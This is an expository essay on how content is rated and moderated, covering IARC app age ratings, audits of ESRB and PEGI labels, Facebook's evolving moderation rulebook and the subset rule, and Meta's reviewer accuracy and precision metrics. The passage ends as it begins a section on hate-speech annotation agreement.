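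App stores wanted a system that worked worldwide. Vance noticed that rating bodies in different countries dealt with much the same content but gave it different weights. She reasoned that they could share the questions and each have its own algorithm. Four bodies launched the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) in 2013: the ESRB, Brazil's ClassInd, Germany's USK and PEGI (Pan-European Game Information). PEGI rates games for most of Europe at 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. Google switched the system on in March 2015 for its app store, which had about two million apps. Vance says the system rated more games that day than the ESRB had in its history. IARC now counts over 19 million games and apps from more than 3 million developers.

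A developer fills in the questionnaire once, for free. IARC's software then assigns an age rating and content descriptors for each region, and the store shows users the local version. The software also assigns "interactive elements", labels showing that an app lets people buy things, talk to strangers or share their location. These labels are the same in every region. No human rater sees the app before the software rates it, but the rating bodies check the results afterwards and can correct a rating in the store. In Germany, the USK may also review a rating after an outside complaint.

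For example, the developer of a slot-machine app that sells virtual coins for real money but never pays out would answer that the app simulates gambling and sells items at random. PEGI decided to rate all new games with simulated gambling 18 from 2020 onwards, so the European algorithm gives the app an 18. The ESRB has no such rule, and the American algorithm will probably give it a T. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023), a study of how game companies disclose random purchases, found that apps of this kind frequently carried this pair of ratings. The notice "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" should appear in both regions. Under these ratings, the app is considered suitable for a 14-year-old in Ohio but not for a 17-year-old in Denmark. The two boards agree on what the app contains but disagree about how bad simulated gambling is for teenagers.

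The system's most useful idea is that the boards share a description of the content, but each board rates it by its own standards. None had to accept another country's views on sex or gambling to join. This also makes disagreements easier to investigate, because an outsider with the questionnaire answers and the boards' algorithms could see whether two ratings differed over the facts or over the weight given to them.

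The description is not neutral, however, because someone has to choose which facts to ask about, and that choice depends on what the boards think might be harmful. The ESRB had to rewrite parts of its questionnaire before PEGI could apply its own criteria to the answers. Apple stayed out of IARC and has its own questionnaire. *QwenSafe* (2026), a study of rating descriptions in app stores, shows how far two questionnaires can diverge. The Netflix app was rated 12+ on both Android phones and iPhones, but the reasons given barely overlapped. Android listed only in-app purchases, while Apple's list included realistic violence, profanity and sexual content.

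A count of conflicting ages is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (2023), a study of children's apps, found that 21.69% of apps had inconsistent age ratings across rating authorities and called many of these confusing. IARC was built to produce different ages in different places, though a parent who sees two of them may well be confused. To show that a rating was wrong, someone would have to compare the developer's answers with the app.

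### Comparing the labels with the games

Haninger and Thompson (2004), in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, checked the ESRB's content descriptors on a random sample of 81 boxed games rated T. They played each game for at least an hour and compared what they saw with the descriptors on the box. They found that 77 of the 79 games with violence had a matching descriptor, but only one of the 12 games that showed alcohol, tobacco or other drugs did. Altogether, 39 games (48%) lacked a descriptor for content that could have earned one.

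Thompson and Haninger repeated the exercise with Karen Tepichin on a random quarter of the 147 M-rated games for the consoles of the time. Their university reported that 81% of the sampled games had content without a matching descriptor (Harvard, 2006).

Vance replied that the researchers had used their own definitions. She said descriptors are meant to explain a rating and point out what would most concern a parent, not to list everything in a game. On that view, a T-rated game in which someone drinks a beer in the background needs no alcohol descriptor. This is a reasonable way to use descriptors, and the American film board does much the same. But a parent who sees no mention of alcohol on the box may easily conclude that the game has none, so the studies do show that an absent descriptor told parents little. Vance also objected that the researchers had played each game for only an hour.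 That could explain why, in seven of the T-rated games, they didn't find content the board had labelled. It doesn't explain the unlabelled content they did find, since longer play could only have turned up more of it.

It is unclear from either study whether the publisher had failed to disclose the content or the raters had seen it and thought it trivial. Loot boxes, which are purchases whose contents the player learns only after paying, are a cleaner test because there is little room for judgment about whether a game sells them. The ESRB and PEGI both announced a label for them in April 2020, with effectively identical definitions, so they should agree on which games need it.

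Xiao found 66 games that both boards had rated and at least one had labelled. Both had labelled 26 of them, or 39%. Most of the gap arose because PEGI had labelled older games retroactively and the ESRB had not. After he removed those games and a few others with a good explanation, the boards agreed on 26 of 31, or 84%. He had excluded games that neither board labelled, so agreement on games without loot boxes could not inflate this figure. He did the coding alone and did not measure inter-rater agreement, arguing that earlier studies had shown the method to be reliable.

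One of the five remaining games was *Genshin Impact*, which PEGI had labelled and the ESRB had not, even though random draws for new characters are central to the game and among its most heavily advertised features. The ESRB admitted the mistake and added the label. It told Xiao that its testers had played the game after release but had largely looked for content that might affect the age rating or the descriptors. Loot boxes affected neither, so the testers missed them.

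Self-rated apps did much worse. Xiao took a random sample of 100 popular games from Google's store that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes, and only 29 displayed the label. He played the other 71 for up to an hour each and found loot boxes in all of them. The American and Danish versions of the store matched on all 100 games because both drew on the same answers, so an audit that only compared the two regions would have found no errors.

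A missing label did not necessarily mean that the developer had lied. IARC told Xiao that the label had reached Google's store only in February 2022 and that games rated earlier didn't need it. It admitted fault for three games. Xiao then looked for newer games without the label and, with little effort, found 11, though IARC said that many of those had also been submitted before the change. He complained to IARC about 84 games, and within weeks 77 of them had the label. The ESRB told him that nobody had ever complained to it about inaccurate labelling, so a correction system that relies on complaints may have had few to act on.

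A self-rated app can also change after its developer has answered the questions. *Detecting and Characterising Mobile App Metamorphosis in Google Play Store* (2024) compared the 2018 and 2023 versions of 4,518 apps and found that 504, about 11%, had a different content rating. It attributes the changes to developers following Google's guidelines more closely and correcting earlier mistakes. If so, a fair number of the 2018 ratings were wrong.

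Software may eventually do some of the checking. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) trained a model to compare a game's rating with the pictures and description on its store page. Of the apps it flagged in the test set, 16.86% had since left the store. The paper cites this as support for the method, but the support is weak because apps leave stores for many reasons. The model was also trained on popular apps on the assumption that their ratings were correct, so it may have learned any errors in those ratings. None of these studies had a board rate a random sample of self-rated apps without seeing the automatic rating, which would be the most direct way to find out how often the questionnaire and the board agree.

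### Rating how a game treats its players

Until recently, loot boxes could add a label to a game but could not raise its age rating with either board. On 12 March 2026 PEGI announced criteria that change this in Europe, and it has applied them to newly submitted games since June. Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update* and Engadget's *PEGI ratings for game releases in Europe will be age-restricted* describe the criteria, which cover purchases, pressure to keep playing and contact with strangers.

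| Feature of the game | PEGI rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Penalties for staying away, such as lost progress | 12 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
| Paid random items, such as loot boxes | 16, in some cases 18 |
| Blockchain items that players need and can trade | 18 |
| Chat with no way to block or report anyone | 18 |

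A football game that sells random packs of player cards, but has nothing else that would concern parents, could have been rated 3 under the old criteria. If its publisher submits it today, it will get at least a 16. Most of the new criteria are rules because a tester can check whether a game has daily quests or a "report" button without judging how harmful they are. The new criteria also give publishers an easy way to earn a lower rating. A studio is unlikely to remove the violence from a war game, but it can turn spending off by default or let players block strangers.

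Rules of this kind can also produce unsuitable ratings, as PEGI's rule on gambling did. In February 2025, PEGI reclassified *Balatro*, in which players score points by making poker hands, and *Luck Be a Landlord*, which is built around a slot machine. It promised finer criteria that would put fantastical versions of gambling closer to a 12 and keep realistic casinos at 18. PEGI did not appear to have published those criteria when the law firm Reed Smith reviewed the 2026 changes. "Fantastical" is a standard, and it is much harder to turn into a multiple-choice question than "contains simulated gambling".

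The new criteria also require information that developers were never asked to provide. PEGI (2026) is gradually adding the criteria to IARC's questionnaire, and its staff may review and change ratings by hand until that is finished. It planned to start reclassifying existing games on 1 October 2026, under specific conditions. The ratings will still not appear on iPhones or on Steam, a large store for PC games, because neither uses PEGI.

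## Platforms turn harm into written rules, 2004 to 2018

A publisher submits a game to a rating board before release, and the board can fine it for an incomplete submission. Social media companies publish whatever their users post, and in these years they mostly reviewed a post only after another user had complained about it. A reviewer then decided whether to remove it. Since 1996 a US federal statute, usually called section 230, has shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, so a company could write almost any rules it liked, or none.

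The companies wrote rules anyway, partly because bullying and abuse drove users away. According to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, Google hired its first team of reviewers after Nicole Wong, a lawyer who joined in 2004, argued for one. Facebook started that year as a network for college students. It banned nudity early on to avoid the police attention that its rival MySpace was getting.

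### From one page to 15,000 words

*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) uses interviews and leaked manuals to reconstruct how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter built their rulebooks. In 2008 Facebook's reviewers had a single page listing things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people. Dave Willner, who worked from that page before he became head of content policy, told Klonick that the items on it weren't wrong, but that the page didn't explain why they were there. For everything else, reviewers went by their feelings. Charlotte Willner, who was a reviewer before him, remembered "Feel bad? Take it down" as most of her training.

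Most reviewers at the time were recent graduates in California, and most users were American students, so the two groups probably felt bad about many of the same things. Even so, Willner didn't believe that forty college students could agree on which posts were racist. As Facebook gained users around the world, it then opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and, with an outsourcing company, another in Hyderabad in 2010.

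In 2009, Willner wrote most of a new rulebook of about 15,000 words, meant to produce the same verdict on a post no matter who reviewed it. He and Jud Hoffman, the global policy manager, went through the old guidance and replaced value judgments with things a reviewer could see. Willner explained to Klonick that you have to tell people to delete photos with orange hats in them, rather than photos with ugly clothes.

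Hoffman's team, for example, based its rule on threats on four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. A post with any three counted as a credible threat, and reviewers removed it. A manual that leaked from one of Facebook's contractors in 2012 gives the example of a user who says he will stab Lisa H. at the frat party, which supplies a method, a target and a place. A promise to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve doesn't count, because the threat has to be possible to carry out. A post that says "Lisa H. is going to be sorry" doesn't count either, because it gives only a target, though Lisa may well find it more frightening than the threat to stab her.

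Bullying was harder to reduce to details. It is usually defined by the history between two people and which of them has more power, and a reviewer looking at one post can see neither. The team decided that if a private individual reported a post as being about them and said they didn't like it, reviewers would take it down. Hoffman was sure that some people abused this rule, and years later he still didn't know whether it had been the right decision.

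YouTube's rules developed in much the same way. In mid-2006 a team of ten moderators worked in shifts from one page of bullet points, and by the autumn they had a six-page booklet. In 2007 the company took down an untitled video of a brutal beating, then learned that the victim was an Egyptian protester. Wong, whose job at Google by then covered YouTube, put the video back and added an exception to the rule against violence. Uploads rose from 20 hours of video a minute in 2009 to 48 in 2011, and a growing list of rules and exceptions largely replaced case-by-case judgments about whether violence was gratuitous. Twitter intervened less. Its policy was to remove a post at a government's request only if the post broke that country's law, and it could cover a sensitive picture with a warning instead of deleting it. By 2016 many people attributed Twitter's stalled growth to abuse on the site,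 and late that year the company gave users new tools for blocking harassment.

### The case for rules

By 2016 Facebook's users were flagging more than a million items a day. Willner had once reviewed about 15,000 photos a day, or roughly two seconds per photo over eight hours. Film raters have two hours to watch a film and can then argue about what they saw. Two seconds is too short to judge whether a picture is "gratuitous", but it is long enough for most people to check for something concrete, such as an orange hat.

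Facebook also wanted the same outcome everywhere. Users in different countries meet in the same conversations, and Willner asked whose rules should apply if a Greek user insults Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user reports it. Facebook applied one set of rules worldwide for most subjects but never achieved complete uniformity. Under the leaked manual, reviewers had to send all attacks on Atatürk and all maps of Kurdistan to a supervisor.

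When Facebook trained reviewers in India in 2010 and 2011, their instructions on sexual pictures listed observable features but ended with a catch-all telling them to take down anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Hoffman said that within a day or two they were removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. He called these decisions incorrect, but the reviewers had followed their instructions by relying on their own feelings about the pictures, which differed from those of Californians.

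Rules also protect users from a reviewer's prejudices. Under the leaked manual, reviewers had to allow kissing "even for same-sex individuals", so a reviewer who found a picture of two men kissing offensive still had to leave it up. Under "Feel bad? Take it down", he would have been right to remove it. The strongest argument for rules seems to be that they let a supervisor tell when a reviewer is wrong. Facebook often gave the same item to several reviewers and sent it to a supervisor if they disagreed. With a specific rule, the supervisor could tell which of them had made a mistake.

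Written rules can be biased too, and Klonick notes that Facebook's reflected distinctly American values. But a critic can point to the biased sentence, and the company can rewrite it for every reviewer at once. The same bias would be far harder to find and correct in the private reactions of several thousand people.

Klonick cites an experiment in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public legal problems with politically loaded facts. The judges largely agreed with each other, as did the lawyers to a lesser degree, while the students and the public tended to decide along political lines. Klonick takes this as support for Facebook's belief that people can learn to set their cultural biases aside. But the experiment is better evidence for long training than for detailed rules, because judges have had decades of practice.

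Some reviewers found the method hard to bear. One in Berlin complained to his team leader about a picture full of blood that the rules allowed, and the leader told him that this was just his opinion. "We're expected to think like machines," the reviewer said, in an account that Digital Trends reported from the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Willner told ProPublica that the approach was utilitarian rather than based on rights, and that "all the rules are mildly upsetting".

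### Why "white men" were protected and "black children" were not

In June 2017 ProPublica published an account of Facebook's internal training documents. On one slide, Facebook asked which group it protected from hate speech, female drivers, black children or white men, and gave white men as the correct answer.

The answer followed from two lists, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* sets out in full. The protected traits were race, sex, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, sexual orientation, gender identity, and serious disability or disease. The unprotected ones included age, occupation, social class, appearance and political ideology. With these lists, a reviewer could decide a case in three steps:

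1. Decide whether the post attacks a group of people, for example with a slur, a curse, a call for violence or a call to exclude them. If it doesn't, leave it up.
2. Identify the traits that define the group.
3. Check whether every one of those traits is protected. If so, remove the post. If even one is unprotected, the group is only a "subset" of a protected category, so leave the post up.

The Week's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech* gives a further pair of examples, Irish women and Irish teens.

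| Group attacked | Protected trait | Other trait | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race | Sex (protected) | Remove |
| Irish women | National origin | Sex (protected) | Remove |
| Black children | Race | Age (unprotected) | Leave up |
| Irish teens | National origin | Age (unprotected) | Leave up |
| Female drivers | Sex | Driving (unprotected) | Leave up |
| Radicalized Muslims | Religious affiliation | Being radicalized (unprotected) | Leave up |

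Reviewers applied the same logic to real posts. Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman, called for killing "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist. Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for a week.

A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that Facebook had started from a presumption in favour of free speech, and that groups such as female drivers hadn't seemed especially sensitive. A better argument for the third step is that if a single protected trait were enough, nobody could curse Catholic bishops who covered up child abuse, because being Catholic is a religious affiliation. Any workable policy has to separate attacks on what people have done from attacks on their race or faith. Facebook separated them by looking for an unprotected trait, which a reviewer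 can do in seconds.

Two reviewers with the lists in front of them should reach the same verdict on "black children" every time, but that verdict is absurd even by the rule's own logic. Every black person is either a child or an adult, so a user could attack all black people by attacking the children in one post and the adults in another. Both posts would stay up, although a single post attacking black people would come down. Mentioning the victims' age does not make the attack less racial. The rule treated "children" like "who covered up child abuse", as a detail that narrowed the target and therefore excused the attack.

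Much of the criticism conflated this problem with a different one, the protection of white men. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that treating all races and sexes alike would "protect the people who least need it". Facebook replied that it needed consistent standards for the whole world, and white men are not a powerful majority in every country. That is a reasonable, if debatable, answer to Citron, but it doesn't justify the subset rule, since it is hard to think of a country where an attack on black children does less harm than one on black adults.

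After the story appeared, Facebook added age to the protected list. This extended protection to black children but left the third step unchanged. ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, published that December, reported that users could still attack poor children or Indian taxi drivers.

The first step also caused trouble, because reviewers had to read it literally. Facebook told ProPublica that it was right to leave up a photograph of a black man with a fried-chicken bucket on his head, captioned with a joke about food stamps in mock dialect, because neither the picture nor the caption contained a specific attack. It also defended removing a woman's comment that "Men really are trash", which it called a gender-based attack. A spokesperson conceded that the guidelines were sometimes blunter than Facebook would like, because they had to work across regions and cultures.

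Facebook dealt with some awkward cases by adding finer rules. After large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe, it made migrants a "quasi-protected" category. Reviewers were to remove comparisons to dirt or disease only in the noun form, so users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". The distinction makes some sense, since the noun equates a person with a thing and the rule is easy to apply, but a Syrian family reading the comments would probably not have felt much difference.

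### The "Napalm Girl" photograph

In 1972 Nick Ut photographed a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running naked down a road after a napalm attack. The picture won a Pulitzer Prize and became one of the best-known images of the war. In 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland included it in a Facebook post about war photographs. Facebook removed the picture for nudity and suspended his account.

Norwegians began posting the photograph in protest, and Facebook removed those copies too, as DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* recounts. It deleted the picture from the page of *Aftenposten*, the country's largest newspaper, and the editor, Espen Egil Hansen, responded with a front-page open letter to Mark Zuckerberg. On 9 September Facebook deleted a copy posted by the prime minister, Erna Solberg. Later that day it gave in and said it would restore the photograph because of its historical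 importance.

The reviewers had applied the rule correctly, because the girl is naked and the rule applied regardless of the reason. Willner told Klonick that Facebook had probably removed the picture thousands of times before, so an auditor measuring how often reviewers agreed about it might have found nearly perfect agreement.

Hansen argued in his letter, which The Quint quotes, that editors have a duty to consider publication "in every single case" and that algorithms written in California should not undermine this duty. A newspaper can work that way because it prints a few dozen pictures a day. Facebook would have needed every reviewer to recognise a photograph from 1972, or to judge whether an unfamiliar picture of a naked child showed a historical event or abuse. It could have let this photograph through with image-matching software, which platforms already used to block known pictures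 of child abuse, but that method works only for pictures that somebody has already considered.

Facebook had already made exceptions to its nudity rule, notably for breastfeeding, after years of protest from mothers. In October 2016 it announced a much broader exception, saying it would begin allowing more posts that people found "newsworthy, significant, or important to the public interest", even if they broke its rules. The company had spent seven years replacing standards with rules, and this exception was a standard that could override them.

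The American film board's exception for swearing works similarly, but several raters watch and discuss every film, so someone can always propose the exception. A Facebook post could be excused only if someone with the authority to do so noticed it, which was more likely when the poster was famous. In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called on Facebook for a ban on Muslims entering the United States, which appeared to break the rule against calls for exclusion. Zuckerberg decided that the post should stay up as part of the political debate, and some employees protested that Facebook was applying its rules unequally. One person close to the decision told ProPublica that the subset rule might have saved the post anyway, if its target was Muslim immigrants rather than Muslims.

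Klonick worried that celebrities and world leaders were gaining most of the power to change the rules. People who couldn't get press coverage had little recourse. Until 2018, Facebook let users appeal the removal of a whole profile, page or group, but not of a single post.

### Facebook publishes its guidelines

Facebook had long published Community Standards, but these were much less detailed than the rules its reviewers used. Outsiders learned about those rules mainly from leaks, the largest of which gave the *Guardian* more than 100 manuals, flowcharts and spreadsheets in May 2017. Users couldn't read the detailed rules, so they got little of the predictability that is one of the main advantages of having rules.

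On 24 April 2018 Facebook published its internal guidelines. Monika Bickert, the company's head of policy, wrote in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) that it wanted to help people understand where it drew the line and to let experts and others suggest improvements. She described the rules as "extremely prescriptive", so that the decisions of more than 7,500 reviewers would be as objective as possible. Facebook also introduced appeals for individual posts, starting with those it had removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. A person would review each appeal, usually within 24 hours.

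The update added more than 5,000 words to the public standards, by Gizmodo's count. A woman whose photograph Facebook had removed could now read that the company generally banned images of female nipples but made exceptions for breastfeeding and breast cancer, and she could cite the relevant exception in her appeal. Critics could look for problems like the "black children" rule without waiting for a leak. Bickert also promised a searchable archive of changes, which would let outsiders see when Facebook had altered a rule and compare the date with the news. Published rules also let researchers compare companies. Carnegie Endowment (2021) later compiled the community standards of 13 platforms into a coded dataset to study how each dealt with influence operations.

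Some of the written rules were still too subjective to check a decision against. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Facebook wrote that it often allowed posts that broke its rules "if we feel that" they were newsworthy. This exception depended on Facebook's own judgment, so a user could not dispute it the way they could dispute whether a photograph showed a nipple.

Outsiders also could not confirm that they had the whole rulebook. Bickert wrote that all reviewers used the guidelines Facebook had just released, but also that the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal ones, so the two could still differ. The published version ran to 27 pages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), whereas Klonick had described an internal document of more than 80. Page counts depend on layout, so the gap by itself does not prove that anything was left out, but services do commonly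 keep a further layer of instructions. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a study by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes services writing detailed guidelines on how reviewers should apply a policy in particular situations.

Outsiders could read the rules but not see how reviewers applied them. Bickert wrote that Facebook audited its reviewers' accuracy every week, but she gave no scores.

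## How consistently platform reviewers apply the rules, 2017 to 2026

Facebook's reviewers knew their accuracy scores because they could lose their jobs over a low one. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes how the scoring worked in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people reviewed posts for Facebook as employees of the contractor Cognizant. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees and used false names for most of them.

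### How a reviewer is scored

A reviewer whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random, and a quality checker, another Cognizant employee who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged those posts again. Facebook's own staff then rechecked some of the checker's decisions. Miguel's accuracy score was roughly the share of his sampled decisions that the checkers agreed with. Facebook's target was 95%, but the Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92% when Newton wrote.

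Miguel had to choose the right reason as well as the right action. If he removed a post as hate speech and the checker thought it was bullying, he lost the point, even though both would have removed the post. The score therefore somewhat understates how often reviewers and checkers agreed on what to take down.

This system treats the checker's opinion as the correct answer. Miguel complained that if he and the checker both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, his decision would count as correct. "This number is fake," he told Newton. That goes too far, since a reviewer who clicked at random would soon get a low score. But the score can't reveal mistakes that the reviewer and the checker share, and people who sit on the same floor and learn from the same managers probably share quite a few. Three former reviewers said that when Facebook's rules didn't explicitly cover erotic choking, a team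 leader decided that such pictures could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. A checker who had heard the team leader's rule would mark decisions that followed it as correct.

Reviewers also had trouble telling which instructions were current. Official changes usually came every other Wednesday and extra guidance came almost daily, often through an internal news feed that showed posts out of order. After the Las Vegas shooting in 2017, managers told reviewers to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up, so two reviewers could give opposite verdicts on it while each followed an instruction from management. Six people told Newton they had made mistakes because they saw an outdated post first.

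Fifty or sixty decisions are too few to give one reviewer a reliable weekly score. In a sample of 55, a third error puts a reviewer below the 95% target. By chance alone, a reviewer who agrees with the checkers 98% of the time would miss the target about one week in ten, and one who agrees only 92% of the time would meet it about one week in six. The average for a site with 1,000 reviewers is much more reliable because random variation mostly cancels out.

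A single disputed verdict could therefore determine whether a reviewer met the target, and reviewers argued hard over these verdicts. They called a successful dispute "getting the point back". One checker in Phoenix began bringing a gun to work after reviewers threatened to beat him up in the car park.

In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report for New York University's business school, Barrett (2020) found similar disputes at other sites and put Facebook's general accuracy target at 98%. Christopher Gray, a reviewer in Dublin, deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot pressing on its chest because he thought it showed a violent death. The checker wasn't satisfied that the baby was dead and marked Gray wrong, and the picture went back up. Gray says his employer eventually dismissed him because his accuracy had slipped to the mid-90s, a score close to the target in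 Phoenix.

Clifford Jeudy, who reviewed posts in Tampa, estimated that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned. At that rate, a reviewer whom the checkers first marked wrong on 6 of 100 decisions would end up with 2 errors, and his score would rise from 94% to 98% even though his decisions hadn't changed. The checkers may often have been wrong, or they may have given in to reviewers who argued, but either way the final score partly measured how persistent a reviewer was.

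### Two outside checks

In December 2017 ProPublica asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 posts, taken from more than 900 that readers had sent in.

| Facebook's answer | Posts |
|---|---|
| The reviewers made a mistake | 22 |
| The decision was right | 19 |
| The post broke the rules, but no reviewer had ruled on it | 6 |
| Not enough information | 2 |

Readers sent in these posts because they already thought the decisions were wrong, so the 45% error rate in this sample doesn't show how often Facebook's reviewers made mistakes overall. Facebook also decided for itself which decisions to call mistakes. Its 22 admissions are more convincing than its 19 defences, because it had little reason to admit mistakes it hadn't made.

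Facebook applied its rules inconsistently to two similar posts. It removed a comment that read "Death to the Muslims" after users had reported it repeatedly. But it told another user that a picture with the message that the only good Muslim is a dead one did not break its rules, and took it down only after ProPublica asked about it. Both posts express a wish for Muslims to die, so neither is a hard case.

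For the second check, Facebook itself set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018 to assess the figures it published about enforcing its rules. The group consisted of seven academics led by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale Law School. Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they wrote their report, according to Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), so the payment did not depend on their conclusions.

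The group found that Facebook's way of auditing its reviewers' accuracy was well designed, "if executed as described". The phrase comes from a summary by Plumb, a Facebook research manager, in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. Facebook gave the members confidential descriptions of its methods and let them question its engineers, but it gave them no user data and didn't ask them to check how it labelled posts. They could therefore judge the audit's design, but not whether Facebook followed it.

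The group's first recommendation was that Facebook publish its accuracy rates. Facebook replied in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) that reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break the rules, so an accurate label is difficult to define. That is true, but Facebook's contractors were already dismissing people for inaccurate labels. If the company trusted an accuracy score enough for that, it is hard to see why the score was too uncertain to publish, at least with a warning.

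The group also suggested comparing reviewers' decisions with how users interpret the rules. Facebook said this would not be meaningful because users often don't know or understand the rules. But the comparison could have shown whether ordinary people who read the published rules could predict the company's decisions, and a low score would have been useful evidence of problems with the rules.

### Precision and prevalence

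Meta, Facebook's parent company, first published a worldwide figure for its moderation mistakes in December 2025. It calls the measure precision, and *Precision* (2025) explains the method. Meta samples the posts it has removed for breaking its rules, and people label each one again. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

Precision = removals that the second labelling upholds / all removals in the sample

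If the second labelling upholds 910 of 1,000 removals, precision is 91%. Meta writes in its example that at a precision of 98% to 99%, between 9,800 and 9,900 of every 10,000 removals would be "incorrectly identified as violating". The rest of the explanation makes clear that "incorrectly" is a misprint for "correctly".

Precision, like Miguel's score, treats as correct the label given by someone applying the company's own rules. It differs in that it also covers removals by software and excludes everything Meta left up, so a platform could achieve very high precision by removing only the most blatant posts.

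Meta estimates what it misses by measuring prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content. It samples views rather than posts and has reviewers label the content shown. A nude picture that a million people see therefore counts a million times as much as a threat that only its victim reads. In 2019 the advisory group asked for a second measure that would count each post once, but Facebook said this would need an entirely new labelling effort and did not make it a priority.

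In the third quarter of 2025, precision (the share of removals that were correct) was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If Instagram's first figure was close to 87%, the share of its removals that were wrong fell from about 13% to 8% in nine months. That would be a big improvement, provided the people who relabelled the posts judged them the same way throughout.

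Meta also announced that in the third quarter of 2025 it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is consistent with a precision of 90%. Out of every 1,000 posts, Meta removed fewer than 10, and about one in ten of those removals was wrong, so it wrongly removed fewer than one post per 1,000. The 0.1% figure is a share of all content, including posts that nobody would consider removing. Precision is more relevant to a user whose post has been removed, because it is the share of removals that were correct.

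An overall percentage can also hide a high error rate for one kind of harm. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 400 million posts as spam with 92% precision and 8 million as threats with 60% precision. Combined precision is still just over 91%, although two in five of the posts removed as threats were not threats. Meta measures precision separately for different harms where it has enough samples to estimate its wrongful removals, so it should be able to report its precision on threats.

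### Errors at scale

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that if they reviewed three million posts a day, they would make 300,000 mistakes. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review some of its decisions, later reported that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At that volume, 99% accuracy would still leave a million mistakes a day, and 99.9% would leave 100,000.

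The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that because moderation will always involve error, people should ask what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error they prefer. Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022) quotes her approvingly, and I think she is right. A platform might accept deleting ten harmless jokes to catch one real threat of murder, but deleting ten harmless photographs to catch one bare breast would be foolish. Requiring 95% accuracy for everything a certificate covers would give these errors equal weight.

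### When the training or the rules change

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11% for the last quarter of 2025, up from 0.06% to 0.07% the quarter before. Meta attributed the rise to improvements in its reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labelled the samples, so users may have seen no more of this content than before.

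Because the harm is so rare, reviewers would have to label only three or four more views in a sample of 10,000 as violating to produce a jump like this. The new labels may well be better, but then the earlier figures were too low. Precision also depends on people labelling samples, so new training could change it in the same way.

In *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues at Facebook (2020) warned that reviewers' mistakes can distort estimates of prevalence. They built a system called CLARA, which estimates how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake and requests another review only when the existing ones leave too much doubt. It needed up to 20% fewer reviews than a majority vote. CLARA infers the true label from the reviewers' votes, sometimes with help from AI models' scores, so although it can discount one careless reviewer, it will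 probably accept a mistake that all the reviewers were trained to make.

Changes to the rules have a similar effect. Facebook had always removed posts that said "I hate all men". In January 2019 it told reviewers to make allowances for recent break-ups, so "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" could stay up. Deleting that post had been the correct decision, but it now counted as an error. In January 2025 Meta announced much broader steps to allow more speech on its platforms. When a change narrows a rule, some posts stop counting as violations, so prevalence can fall even if people see the same posts as before.

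In 2019 the advisory group asked Facebook to account for rule changes in its figures, and Facebook agreed that such changes could affect them. One solution would be to keep a fixed set of posts and have reviewers relabel it under both the old and new rules after every important change. An outsider could then tell how much of a rise or fall in the figures came from changes in labeling.

In early 2022, Facebook reported that its human reviewers had temporarily become less accurate on posts about drugs. The number of people requesting appeals rose from 80,000 to 104,000 in a quarter. Platformer noted that the company didn't say why.

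### How far people agree about hate speech

The Phoenix accuracy score did not correct for agreement by chance, so its 92% may overstate how consistently reviewers applied the rules. A policy manager there told Newton that most of what reviewers saw was harmless. Suppose the reviewer and the checker each want to remove 10% of the posts in the queue, and they agree on 92% of all posts. In every 100 posts, both would remove the same 6, and each would remove 4 that the other would leave up. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be only 0.56. If each wanted to remove half of the posts, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

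Academic researchers have measured chance-corrected agreement directly, particularly on hate speech. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) was an early attempt, which used German posts about the refugee crisis to test whether agreement depended on the exact question put to annotators. Several recent studies give a better idea of how much results vary:

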